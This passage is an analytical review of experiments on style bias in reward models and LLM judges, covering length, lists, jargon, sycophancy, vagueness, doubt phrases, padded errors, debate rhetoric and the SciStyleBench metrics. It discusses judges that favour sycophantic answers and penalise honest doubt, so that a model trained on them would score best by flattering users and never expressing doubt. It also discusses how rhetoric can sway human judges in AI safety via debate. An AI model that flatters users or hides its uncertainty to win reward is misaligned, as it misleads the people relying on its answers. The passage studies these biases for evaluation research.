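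| Vagueness | Much lower than the models' | About 61 | Over 50 | |

The researchers give no figure for miscalibration on length, but their average of 39.4% across the five attributes implies that it was 44% or less. The last column is a calculation from the two skews. It shows how often a model would disagree with people if it kept its overall skew but picked its pairs without regard to their preferences. If m is the model's skew and h is the people's:

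Expected miscalibration = m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

Most of the low miscalibration for structure comes from the skews rather than from good judgement. Two judges who each choose the list nine times out of ten will seldom disagree, even if they choose at random. For jargon, the reward models did no better than chance at picking the technical answers that people liked. They chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they didn't favour it overall, but they rejected it much less often than people did.

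People's rates come from majority votes, which exaggerate a shared preference. If each person independently chose the list 80% of the time, a majority of three would choose it about 90% of the time. By the same calculation, a majority rate of 33.7% for longer answers means individuals chose them about 39% of the time, which is closer to the reward models' 60.1% but still well below it.

The human verdicts on individual pairs were also noisy. The researchers scored each unanimous vote as 100% agreement and each two-to-one vote as 67%, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Three people guessing between two answers would average 75%. Agreement averaged 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness. People preferred the shorter answer in about 59 of the 89 length pairs with a clear winner, but the low agreement means that another three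 people could easily have reached a different verdict on many of those pairs. No model could reach the zero miscalibration that the researchers describe as ideal with labels this noisy.

### What the evaluators preferred

The three evaluators chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. People chose it about half the time, and the reward models were close to people's rate. The evaluators were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness.

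A rate of 50% can mean that people had no preference or that they had strong preferences in opposite directions. The low agreement on sycophancy suggests that many of them were close to indifferent. GPT-4o was instructed not to be "over the top" in these rewrites, so some of the changes may have been slight. The crowdworkers were also judging answers that agreed with someone else's opinion. Chatbot users might like an answer more when it agrees with their own, so the experiment may understate how much they reward sycophancy.

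### Lists and markdown

Other evidence on lists is mixed. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly prefer lists, bold text, links and emojis. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found that most models preferred formatted text much more strongly than people did. The experiment compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold text and lists. On 30 pairs, four of five model judges chose the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

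The human rates of 89.5% and 57% are less contradictory than they look because the first comes from majority votes and the second from individual choices. A sample of 30 pairs with two annotators also leaves a wide margin of error. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their crowdworkers to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the answers, which may have made them give layout more weight. The evaluators were asked only which answer was better.

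The edits also differed. GPT-4o had to make an answer "more structured", which could include putting its points in a better order, and that would help readers. Neither experiment can show whether a model's preference for lists is generally a bias or good taste, because lists suit some questions better than others.

### Padding and completeness

Soumik also tested whether judges who prefer longer answers are rewarding padding. In 50 pairs, a model expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In another 25, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, so the longer version was better. A judge that values completeness but not padding should prefer the longer answer only in the second set.

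The verdicts on the expanded answers varied by model. The bias score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Bias towards the expanded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the complete answer over the cut one in at least 88% of pairs. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favoured useful length but not padding, while the other three favoured both. An average over several evaluators, like the one in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, can hide such differences. But the cut answers are an easy test, since a judge that always picks the longer text would score 100%. The expanded answers also added "detail and elaboration", which some readers might find useful even without new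 facts.

### Whether only the style changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues report no content check on their pairs. They illustrate each attribute with short answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise, and only the list leaves the content alone:

| Attribute | Plain | Restyled | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Three benefits in a sentence | The same three benefits, numbered | Presentation only |
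| Length | "improves cardiovascular health" | "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality" | The claim: a fact becomes a possibility |
| Length | (nothing) | "at least 30 minutes daily" | The claim: the benefits now depend on an amount of exercise |
| Length | "reduces stress" | "notable reductions in cortisol levels" | The claim: it now names a hormone and suggests a large effect |
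| Jargon | Helps maintain a healthy body weight | "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization" | The claim: exercise now works by breaking down fat |
| Sycophancy | "as shown by research" | "just as your insightful question suggests" | The evidence: praise for the user replaces research |
| Vagueness | "lowering inflammation and diabetes risk" | "supports health" | The claim: two specific effects become a general one |

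The longer answer is also full of technical language, such as "muscular fortification", so a judge's response to it can't be attributed to length alone. A reader could prefer it for the practical advice about 30 minutes a day, or reject it because the plain version is easier to read. These examples can't show how often the 500 test pairs had similar problems, but GPT-4o's instructions made some likely. The instructions for length and structure were to change "*nothing* else", but those for the other three attributes had no such restriction.

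The instructions for jargon called for a restyled answer for technically proficient readers and a plain answer that non-experts could easily understand. The plain version may therefore have been simpler than a chatbot's ordinary answer, which would widen the contrast. Crowdworkers had good reason to choose it, because a general reader can't use an answer that is hard to follow. Specialists might have chosen differently, so the 20.9% may not apply to them.

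Sycophancy can change an answer's conclusion. If someone asks whether modern art is just lazy, a sycophantic answer may claim that it is to validate the user's view. A judge who prefers that answer may like its friendly tone or agree with its claim. Adding praise to an otherwise unchanged answer would test more directly how judges respond to flattery.

The vague and plain answers differ in content by design. GPT-4o was told to write the vague version by mentioning a wider range of topics without giving enough detail about any of them. It then wrote the plain version by choosing the most relevant topic and explaining it in more depth, at about the same length. Because the pairs compare breadth with depth, the reward models' preference for the broad answer isn't evidence that style outweighs substance, though it may be a serious fault in a judge of scientific answers.

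For the structure pairs, the paper prints the instruction for removing agreeable language where the instruction for removing structure should be. This is probably a printing mistake. If the researchers had used that instruction, many plain versions would have kept their lists, and people would have had little reason to choose the other version 89.5% of the time.

### Traces in the training data

To look for the source of the reward models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. When only one answer was structured, human labellers chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A model trained on these labels could learn to treat lists and technical terms as signs of quality.

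The researchers then correlated the difference in each attribute between two answers with the judges' choices in the test pairs. A correlation of +1 would mean that the answer with more of the attribute always won, and −1 that it always lost. The average over the five attributes was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The researchers describe the attributes as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but it matters more that, on average, people leaned slightly against these attributes while the model leaned towards them.

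This doesn't prove that the imbalances in the training data caused the models' preferences. The preference for jargon in the data was small, and the original answers differed in many ways besides the attribute, so technical answers may have won because they were more accurate. The researchers suggest that people may also have noticed the attributes more in the test pairs, because those answers differed in fewer other ways.

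### Repair with added pairs

The proposed fix adds counterfactual rewrites to the training data. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had the attribute and used GPT-4o to add it to the answer people had rejected. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per attribute, with the original preferred answer still marked as better. For structure and jargon, they also added ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

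Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same. The benefits were uneven:

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
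| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models already chose the restyled answer about as often as people did, or less often, so reducing their skew toward it moved them further from people's choices.

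This overcorrection happens because the answer with the attribute is the worse one in every new pair. A reward model can learn that lists are bad, when the aim was to stop it from treating lists as a sign of quality. It would have less reason to learn a penalty if the better answer sometimes had the list.

Miscalibration can also fall without better judgement. A model that always rejected jargon would disagree with people on only 20.9% of pairs. After the repair, the reward models chose jargon about 22% of the time. By the formula for chance disagreement, this change alone would lower miscalibration by about 15 points, close to the 17 the researchers observed. The models may have learned mainly to reject jargon more often, without getting better at recognising when people find it useful.

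The researchers also combined the new pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in a single round of training. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness, while the RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9%.

### What repaired reward models do in training

Overcorrection for length persists in some later reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested newer models, including some from the Skywork family, on school mathematics problems. Each correct solution came in a version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. Several of the models were less likely to prefer the correct solution to a wrong one when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and some of the models penalised length enough to favour a short wrong answer. The researchers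 reduced this bias by removing one direction from the model's internal representation of the text, but the same method was not effective against sycophancy.

Fixing a bias in one attribute can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training a small Llama model with a newer Skywork reward model and subtracting points for length. The model's answers became shorter, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

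Counterfactual pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* can't reveal this kind of failure, because a language model in training writes new answers that may be unlike any in the test set. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated only on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected it. This is true even if the researcher knows the true quality of every answer. The paper recommends using the repaired reward model to train at least two language models or select among their answers, then checking the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repairs it surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out these failures.

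## Restyled answers whose correctness is known

A judge who picks the longer answer may be biased or may have found it more useful, and counting preferences can't distinguish the two. If one answer is known to be right and the other wrong, a researcher can count the judge's mistakes before and after restyling the answers. That count can change even if the judge is no worse at telling right from wrong, because restyling can make the judge stricter towards every answer.

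### Phrases of certainty and doubt

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of tests in which answers include an added epistemic marker, a phrase that expresses certainty or doubt. The researchers took the 20 phrases of each kind that language models use most often and sampled them by frequency. The most common were "I am confident" and "I'm not sure". They instructed GPT-4o to add a phrase to each answer without changing the meaning, then checked the results and edited 2% to 4% of them.

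The first test used 2,000 chatbot answers to factual questions. Five models saw the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and said whether the chatbot was correct. These are the percentages of right verdicts on 1,000 answers by GPT-4, of which 844 were correct:

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, certain | Correct, doubtful | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, certain | Incorrect, doubtful |
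|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 61.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 73.7 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 91.1 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |

The paper's main table swaps GPT-4-turbo's results for correct and incorrect answers, as the breakdown by source of question shows. The paper describes this model as an exception that favoured answers with markers, but the exception disappears when the columns are corrected, as they are above. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy falls only slightly on correct answers that express doubt, but random variation is an unlikely cause, because 3.7% of its verdicts changed from right to wrong and only 0.5% changed from wrong to right.

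Phrases expressing doubt made every judge reject more answers, whether they were right or wrong. Averaging each judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers separates this strictness from a loss of skill. The small Llama model's average fell only from 70.9% to 67.5%, although its accuracy on correct answers halved. The large Llama model's average rose by 2.7 points, and the averages for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo hardly changed. GPT-4o's average fell from 87.4% to 81.2%, which was the only change clearly larger than chance given how few incorrect answers there were. For most of these judges, the phrases changed how strict they were more than how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

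The second test used 823 instructions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. The judges had no reference answer and had to choose between the two. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results:

| Judge | Neither doubtful | Wrong answer doubtful | Correct answer doubtful | Both doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 94.1 | 46.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 95.5 | 72.0 | 87.2 |
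| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3 | 90.4 | 58.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 96.2 | 88.3 | 93.1 |

Here the phrases did make the judges wrong more often. Every judge lost more accuracy when the correct answer expressed doubt than it gained when the wrong answer did. If one answer in each pair, chosen at random, expresses doubt, accuracy falls by 6.6 points for the small Llama model and 1.1 points for GPT-4o.

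Expressions of certainty also counted against an answer. All five judges chose a correct answer that expressed doubt more often when the wrong answer expressed certainty than when it was worded plainly. Clumsy writing may be part of the reason. One printed example is "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds", which any reader might mark down. The researchers had no control that inserted an equally awkward phrase unrelated to certainty.

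They tried two remedies on the large Llama model: warning it that the markers might be deceptive, and telling it to reason before answering. In the pairs, the loss from doubt in the correct answer fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. But on GPT-4's correct single answers, the loss rose from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

### When marking down doubt is a mistake

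In the first test, rejecting a correct answer that expresses doubt is usually an error. The judge has the reference answer and only has to say whether the chatbot's answer matches it, and putting "I'm not sure, but" before the correct name doesn't change whether it matches.

People given this task mostly ignored the phrases. Nine people judged 100 of the answers, three for each version, and were 87.3% accurate on plain answers, 87.3% on answers that expressed certainty and 87.0% on answers that expressed doubt. GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the full set fell by about ten points when the answers expressed doubt. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, who responded strongly to such phrases, had no reference answer to check.

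Some of the phrases change the claim, however. "Seems unlikely" and "I don't know" make up 11% of the phrases of doubt, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" makes up another 10%. An answer that calls the right name unlikely is no longer right, and a judge can fairly treat "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer" as a refusal to answer. These cases can't explain the small Llama model's 47-point loss. They could explain much of GPT-4o's 19-point loss, although GPT-4-turbo and the large Llama model lost only about three points on the same texts. Separate results for each phrase would help settle this, but the paper combines them.

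In the second test, a judge that can't work out which answer is right has some reason to use expressed doubt as a clue. Doing so helped the readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues when the wording matched the model's confidence. It couldn't help in the second test because the researchers added doubt to correct and wrong answers alike.

Penalising expressions of doubt does more harm when developers use these verdicts to train or rank models. To encourage honesty, a grader would have to penalise a wrong answer less when it expresses doubt. These judges instead rejected answers that expressed doubt more often, whether they were right or wrong, so a model would score best by never expressing doubt. The researchers also had the large Llama model compare answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added phrases of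 doubt to GPT-4o's answers.

### Polished pairs and padded errors

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* restyled whole answers from JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs in which one answer is objectively right. One variant polished both answers, and the other padded only the wrong answer to about 1.5 times its original length. Seven models judged both variants, but the paper releases those verdicts only as data files and reports no accuracy figures for them.

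It does print results for a similar test on its own collection, JudgerEva. For 2,092 questions from exams and other public sources, GPT-4o wrote a flawed rival to the right answer, with one planted error. It then polished both answers, or padded the flawed one to about twice its length. The first two columns below show how often each judge was right on both the plain pair and the restyled pair:

| Judge | Right on plain and polished (%) | Right on plain and padded (%) | Implied change in accuracy from padding (points) |
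|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0 | 85.3 | −12.5 to −8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0 | 64.0 | −33.8 to −28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7 | 92.9 | −5.5 to +4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2 | 82.0 | −15.7 to −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0 | 85.5 | −12.2 to −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 62.0 | −32.3 to −23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8 | 51.0 | −41.0 to −22.2 |

The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for plain and padded pairs, but its other figures put bounds on the change. GPT-4o, for example, was right on both the plain and the polished version of 90.3% of pairs, so it was right on at least that share of plain pairs. It was right on both the plain and the padded version of only 62.0%, so padding turned at least 28.3% of its verdicts from right to wrong. Padding changed 33.3% of its verdicts in all, so at most 5.0% went from wrong to right, and accuracy fell by at least 23.3 percentage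 points. The ranges for the two Gemini models are approximate because about 2% of their verdicts are missing.

Padding therefore made six of the seven judges less accurate, three of them by more than 20 points. That is surprising for GPT-4o, which showed no preference for expanded answers in Soumik's experiment. Soumik's judges compared an answer with a longer version of itself, while these judges had the harder task of finding one subtle error, which the extra text may have hidden. These judges also had instructions to consider completeness, so a judge that missed the error had a reason to choose the fuller answer.

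The padding test, which lengthens only the wrong answers, can reveal only a bias toward long answers. A judge biased against them would reject the padded errors and look more accurate. *One Bias After Another* padded the correct solutions instead, and several reward models did worse because they penalized length. A full test would pad each answer in turn.

Polishing both answers tests whether a judge can still find the error after the wording changes, and most of the judges could. It can't reveal a preference for polish, since neither answer has an advantage. The rewrites may also have made some pairs harder to judge fairly. In a quarter of the JudgerEva pairs, the right answer qualifies a claim and the planted error is to state it as absolute. GPT-4o had to make both answers more formal and authoritative, which could remove the qualification that made one of them right. The instructions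 ruled out factual changes, but the paper reports checking only the length of the polished versions.

### Student solutions in a standard format

The reverse test is to start with a judge's mistakes and check whether a change of style removes them. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten exam solutions by high school students, along with experts' scores. Gemini 3 Pro's score was wrong by two points or more on 28.7% of these solutions, but on only 12.8% of language models' solutions to the same problems.

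Students write less tidily than models, which might explain the gap. To test this, the researchers took 72 student solutions that Gemini had misjudged by at least two points and had a model rewrite them with standard notation, numbered steps and textbook phrasing. The rewriting model saw the solution but not the problem, and was told to preserve every error and gap. Gemini's score was still wrong by two points or more on 64 of the 72 rewrites (88.9%) and matched the expert's score exactly on two.

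Choosing cases because the judge failed on them should have made the rewrites look more effective than they were. Suppose an expert gives a solution 5 points, and Gemini would give it 6 on two readings out of three and 7 on the third. The solution enters the set only if Gemini gives it 7. A second reading then has a two-thirds chance of producing a 6, which counts as an improvement even if the solution is unchanged. Some of the eight improved cases may have improved for this reason. A second reading of the unchanged solutions would have measured this noise, but Mao and colleagues don't report one. Even with this bias in their favor, the rewrites fixed few of the errors.

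This is good evidence that untidy writing didn't cause most of Gemini's large errors, but it doesn't show that presentation has no effect on Gemini's scores. Most of the large errors were scores that were too high. In one printed case, an expert gave a solution 2 points out of 14 and Gemini gave it 11, even though Gemini had detected the serious algebra mistake. If tidy writing earns extra points, rewriting such a solution would leave its score too high or raise it further, and the case would still count as a failure. The count also misses partial improvements, because an error that shrinks from nine points to two is still a failure.

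Mao and colleagues also measured how well a small language model could predict each next step in the flawed parts of the solutions. The score averaged 0.110 for students' own steps and 0.327 for steps by language models. Rewriting the students' steps lowered it to 0.060. The researchers take this as a sign that the students' reasoning itself is unfamiliar to models. By this measure, the rewrites also didn't make student work resemble model-written work, so the experiment can't show how Gemini would judge the students' reasoning in prose familiar to models.

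### Restyled speeches in a debate

In AI safety via debate, an opponent is supposed to expose weak arguments, and this might protect the judge from being swayed by style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by restyling one side of debates with a known answer. Two language models argued over who committed the crime in a detective story, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its argument and gave a rebuttal.

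The researchers used four stories. For each one, a model rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four techniques. There were 68 versions, including the unaltered debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose between the suspects, and those who chose the culprit got a 50-cent bonus.

If A is the side that speaks first and B is its opponent, the effect of restyling is

Shift = ½ × [P(A wins when A is restyled) − P(A wins when B is restyled)]

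Side A won 67% of the verdicts when its own speeches were restyled and 50% when its opponent's were. Half the difference is 8.5 points, close to the 8.6 points that the researchers estimated from a model of all the verdicts (95% interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The techniques had similar estimated effects:

| Technique | Shift (points) | 95% interval | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | The evidence: the side gains another supporting reason |
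| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | The order in which information appears |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | Presentation only, if the rewrite worked as intended |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | The reasoning: it now contains errors such as false dilemmas |

None of the four effects is statistically significant on its own, and the interval for jargon, the cleanest test of style, includes zero. The combined result therefore shows that rhetoric can influence judges in a debate, but it doesn't show that style can do so when the arguments stay the same.

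The design also weakened the protection that debate is meant to provide. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original argument, so it couldn't point out a new fallacy or challenge an extra reason as it could in a live debate.

The way the researchers selected rewrites probably increased the effect as well. Six language models judged every debate, and the researchers replaced any rewrite that didn't move at least one model towards the restyled side or that moved any model away from it. The 8.6 points therefore come from rewrites that had already influenced a model, and unselected rewrites might have less effect on people.

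The judges' accuracy had little room to fall because it averaged close to the 50% expected from guessing. They found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers had chosen innocent suspects whom many readers of the stories thought guilty. Half the gap between the two figures is 11 points, so speaking first may have helped about as much as verbosity, the technique with the largest estimated effect. But each figure comes from two different stories, so the stories may account for some of the gap.

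People who noticed the technique may have resisted it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the restyled side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But participants identified the restyled side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), models judged a neutral true answer against a persuasive false one, at lengths from 30 to 300 words. Most models were least likely to make a confident mistake at 90 to 120 words. Only the false answers were persuasive, so the experiment can't show whether the same style would have helped the true ones.

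Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by restyling the honest and dishonest sides equally often, but they never restyled both in the same debate. Both debaters can learn a technique if training rewards it. In EMBER's pairs, doubt in one answer changed accuracy by up to 30 points, while doubt in both answers changed it by less than four. Restyling both sides of a debate would show whether the effects of rhetoric also cancel out.

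## Research ideas in fifteen variants

When a restyled debate speech gained votes, the cause could have been its tone or a reason the rewrite added. Researchers can separate these effects by varying both style and substance in one experiment. Ji and colleagues did this with SciStyleBench, a set of 600 research ideas in 15 versions each. Some versions are meant to change only the presentation, while others are meant to make the idea itself better or worse.

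Language models can propose research ideas much faster than anyone can test them, so developers use other models to judge which ideas deserve time and money. A judge biased toward grand language could direct those resources to the wrong projects.

### The versions

Ji and colleagues took the ideas from papers at NeurIPS and ICLR, two machine learning conferences, and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write the versions. The examples here are invented, for a proposal to have a language model check its own arithmetic:

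| Version | What the rewrite does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Keeps the original text | "Checking each step may reduce arithmetic errors. We compare it with one final check on 1,000 problems." |
| Paraphrase | Changes the wording | "A model may make fewer arithmetic errors if it checks every step. We test this against a single final check on 1,000 problems." |
| Plain core | Removes rhetoric | "Step-by-step checks may reduce arithmetic errors. Test: compare with one final check, 1,000 problems." |
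| Verbose | Adds detail | "The model checks the first step, then the second, and so on to the end." |
| Grand narrative | Adds a broad vision | "This is a step towards machines that reason reliably." |
| Overconfident | Expresses more certainty | "Checking each step will reduce errors." |
| Novelty emphasis | Stresses originality | "For the first time, a model checks every step." |
| Application framing | Stresses practical value | "Schools could use this in tutoring software." |
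| Hollow | Removes support but stays persuasive | "A powerful checking process will transform arithmetic." |
| Flawed | Adds a logical weakness | "We compare step-by-step checks on easy problems with a final check on hard ones." |
| Enriched | Adds substance | "Both methods get the same computing time, so extra time can't explain the result." |

The other four versions each combine more than one change. "Deceptive hollow" describes an empty idea in grand, novel-sounding language, and "confident flaw" states faulty reasoning with certainty. "Verbose enriched" adds detail and substance. "Ultimate hype" combines the grand, novelty and application styles without deliberately changing the idea.

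Some of the style edits also change claims. The overconfident version makes a stronger prediction, and the novelty version adds "for the first time", which is a claim about earlier research. A judge who has read a paper that already tried the method should give that version a lower score.

### The human check

Two annotators compared 320 pairs of source ideas and rewrites, and a further review settled their disagreements. They found that 93.1% of the pairs kept the same scientific substance, 90.9% seemed equal in quality, and 97.9% differed mainly in presentation. The detailed results cover only 240 pairs, 40 for each of six rewrites:

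| Rewrite | Same substance (%) | Same quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Plain core | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| Verbose | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Overconfident | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Grand narrative | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Ultimate hype | 87.5 | 82.5 |

The breakdown leaves out the novelty and application versions, which could account for the missing 80 pairs at 40 each. The most elaborate rewrites did worst, with about one hype version in six changing the apparent quality of the idea. The samples of 40 are also small, so the 92.5% for verbose versions (37 of 40 pairs) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

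The annotators checked whether the research question, method, variables and contribution stayed the same. An overconfident version could pass this check even though its prediction had become stronger. The reported check also leaves out the hollow, flawed and enriched versions, so the experiment relies on DeepSeek-V3 having made those ideas worse or better as instructed.

### Whether added detail is only style

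The verbose version is supposed to expand an idea "with additional detail", while the enriched version adds "substantive information", but a rewriter could make the same edit under either instruction. Asked to expand "the model checks each step", a rewriter could say that the model starts with the first step and ends with the last, which adds nothing. But it could also specify that a second model, trained on worked solutions, does the checking. This new choice of method gives a judge more information about whether the project is feasible.

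Detail matters especially in a proposal. Unlike the whole papers that other researchers have rewritten for AI reviewers, a proposal has no results yet, so a judge has to estimate from the description whether the project would work. A verbose version can keep the substance fixed if it only restates points or spells out what the original implies. The human check suggests that most of the verbose versions did this, but the instruction didn't require it.

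*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a tool that also combines style edits with deliberate changes of substance, has the same ambiguity. Its longer versions contain "additional explanation", yet a judge passes only if it gives them the original score. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) shows why it matters whether added text is informative. In the automated scoring system it tested, adding words without meaningful content didn't raise scores, but adding text with some new information raised them very slightly.

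### The Style Bias Index

The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. The Style Bias Index (SBI) measures how much these scores change with style. For each idea and each of the five qualities, it takes

|(styled − plain) − (paraphrase − plain)|

and averages the results. Each word stands for that version's score. The formula seems to measure the effect of a style against the plain version and then subtract the effect of ordinary rewording. But the plain score appears in both brackets and cancels out:

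|styled − plain − paraphrase + plain| = |styled − paraphrase|

If the plain version scores 5, the paraphrase 6 and the verbose version 7, the index is 1. It would still be 1 if the plain version scored 9, because the index uses the paraphrase as its reference, not the plain version.

As in RATE, comparing two rewrites should cancel the rewriter's polish on average. But random errors cancel only if the differences keep their signs, and taking the absolute value removes the signs.

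Suppose a judge ignores style completely and gives every text a 6 or a 7 at random. The styled version and the paraphrase will differ by one point half the time, so the index will be 0.5. The average signed difference will be zero, which is the correct answer. More generally, if a judge's errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, noise alone produces an expected index of

2σ ÷ √π ≈ 1.13σ

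Random errors of half a point would therefore be enough to produce an index of 0.564. The judges in SciStyleBench averaged 0.566 when they received no help with style.

Other experiments suggest that noise can matter this much. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score the same answers ten times each, at a setting that allows random variation. Even the most consistent models gave their most common score only 70–80% of the time, and a small Llama model did so less than half the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

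Dev and colleagues include duplicates of each text to measure this noise. Ji and colleagues report no repeated scoring, but they could estimate a noise floor from their existing scores by averaging the absolute gap between each original and its paraphrase. That gap includes both random variation and the effect of harmless rewording, so only an index clearly above it would suggest a response to style.

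Ji and colleagues also don't state the score scale, which makes the size of the index hard to interpret. A gap of 0.566 covers 14% of the range from 1 to 5, but only 6% of the range from 1 to 10. Rescaling wouldn't fully solve this. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing a judge's rating scale shifted scores by about 0.10 on average, even after normalisation, and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category.

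### Recognising substance

The other two measures test whether a judge gives the better idea a higher score:

Substance Recognition Rate (SRR) = (pairs in which the stronger idea scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

Adversarial Win Rate (AWR) = (pairs in which the stronger, plain idea beats the weaker, persuasive one) ÷ (all pairs)

The SRR compares the plain version with the enriched, hollow and flawed ones. The hollow version keeps its persuasive language, so even this measure partly depends on how judges weigh substance against style.

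Ties count as failures in both measures, so a judge that gives every idea the same score gets 0. A judge that scores at random gets less than 0.5, because it fails on every tie and succeeds on only half of the remaining pairs. An SRR of 0.504, the average for judges without help, is therefore better than chance, but how much better depends on the number of ties.

Girrbach and colleagues show how much ties can matter. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave the preferred answer a strictly higher score in only 50.1% of pairs and at least an equal score in 92.6%, so 42.5% of the pairs were ties. When the scores differed, the preferred answer had the higher one about 87% of the time. Ji and colleagues don't report the share of ties, so an SRR near a half could come from a judge that often guesses or from a careful judge with a coarse scale.

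### Results with different amounts of literature

Each judge worked in three settings: without any literature, with titles and abstracts from a fixed collection for the idea's field, and with those of 50 papers retrieved for that particular idea. All versions of an idea came with the same papers. These are the averages for four general-purpose models, calculated from their individual results:

| Literature | SBI | SRR | AWR |
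|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fixed collection | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Retrieved for the idea | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| All settings | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |

The retrieved papers made the scores less sensitive to style, but also to substance. DeepSeek-V3.2's SBI fell from 0.487 without literature to 0.202 with retrieved papers, while its SRR fell from 0.76 to 0.40. Its scores may just have become more alike. OpenReviewer, a Llama model trained to review papers, is an extreme case. With the fixed collection, its SBI was only 0.078, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. Ji and colleagues attribute this to its scores collapsing towards a single value.

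Style affected clarity scores most, with an index of 1.185, followed by feasibility scores at 0.702. The change in clarity scores may not be bias, since some rewrites are easier to read. If clarity has equal weight in the overall index of 0.566, leaving it out would lower the index to about 0.41. Feasibility scores may also have changed for a good reason if the verbose versions added useful details about the method.

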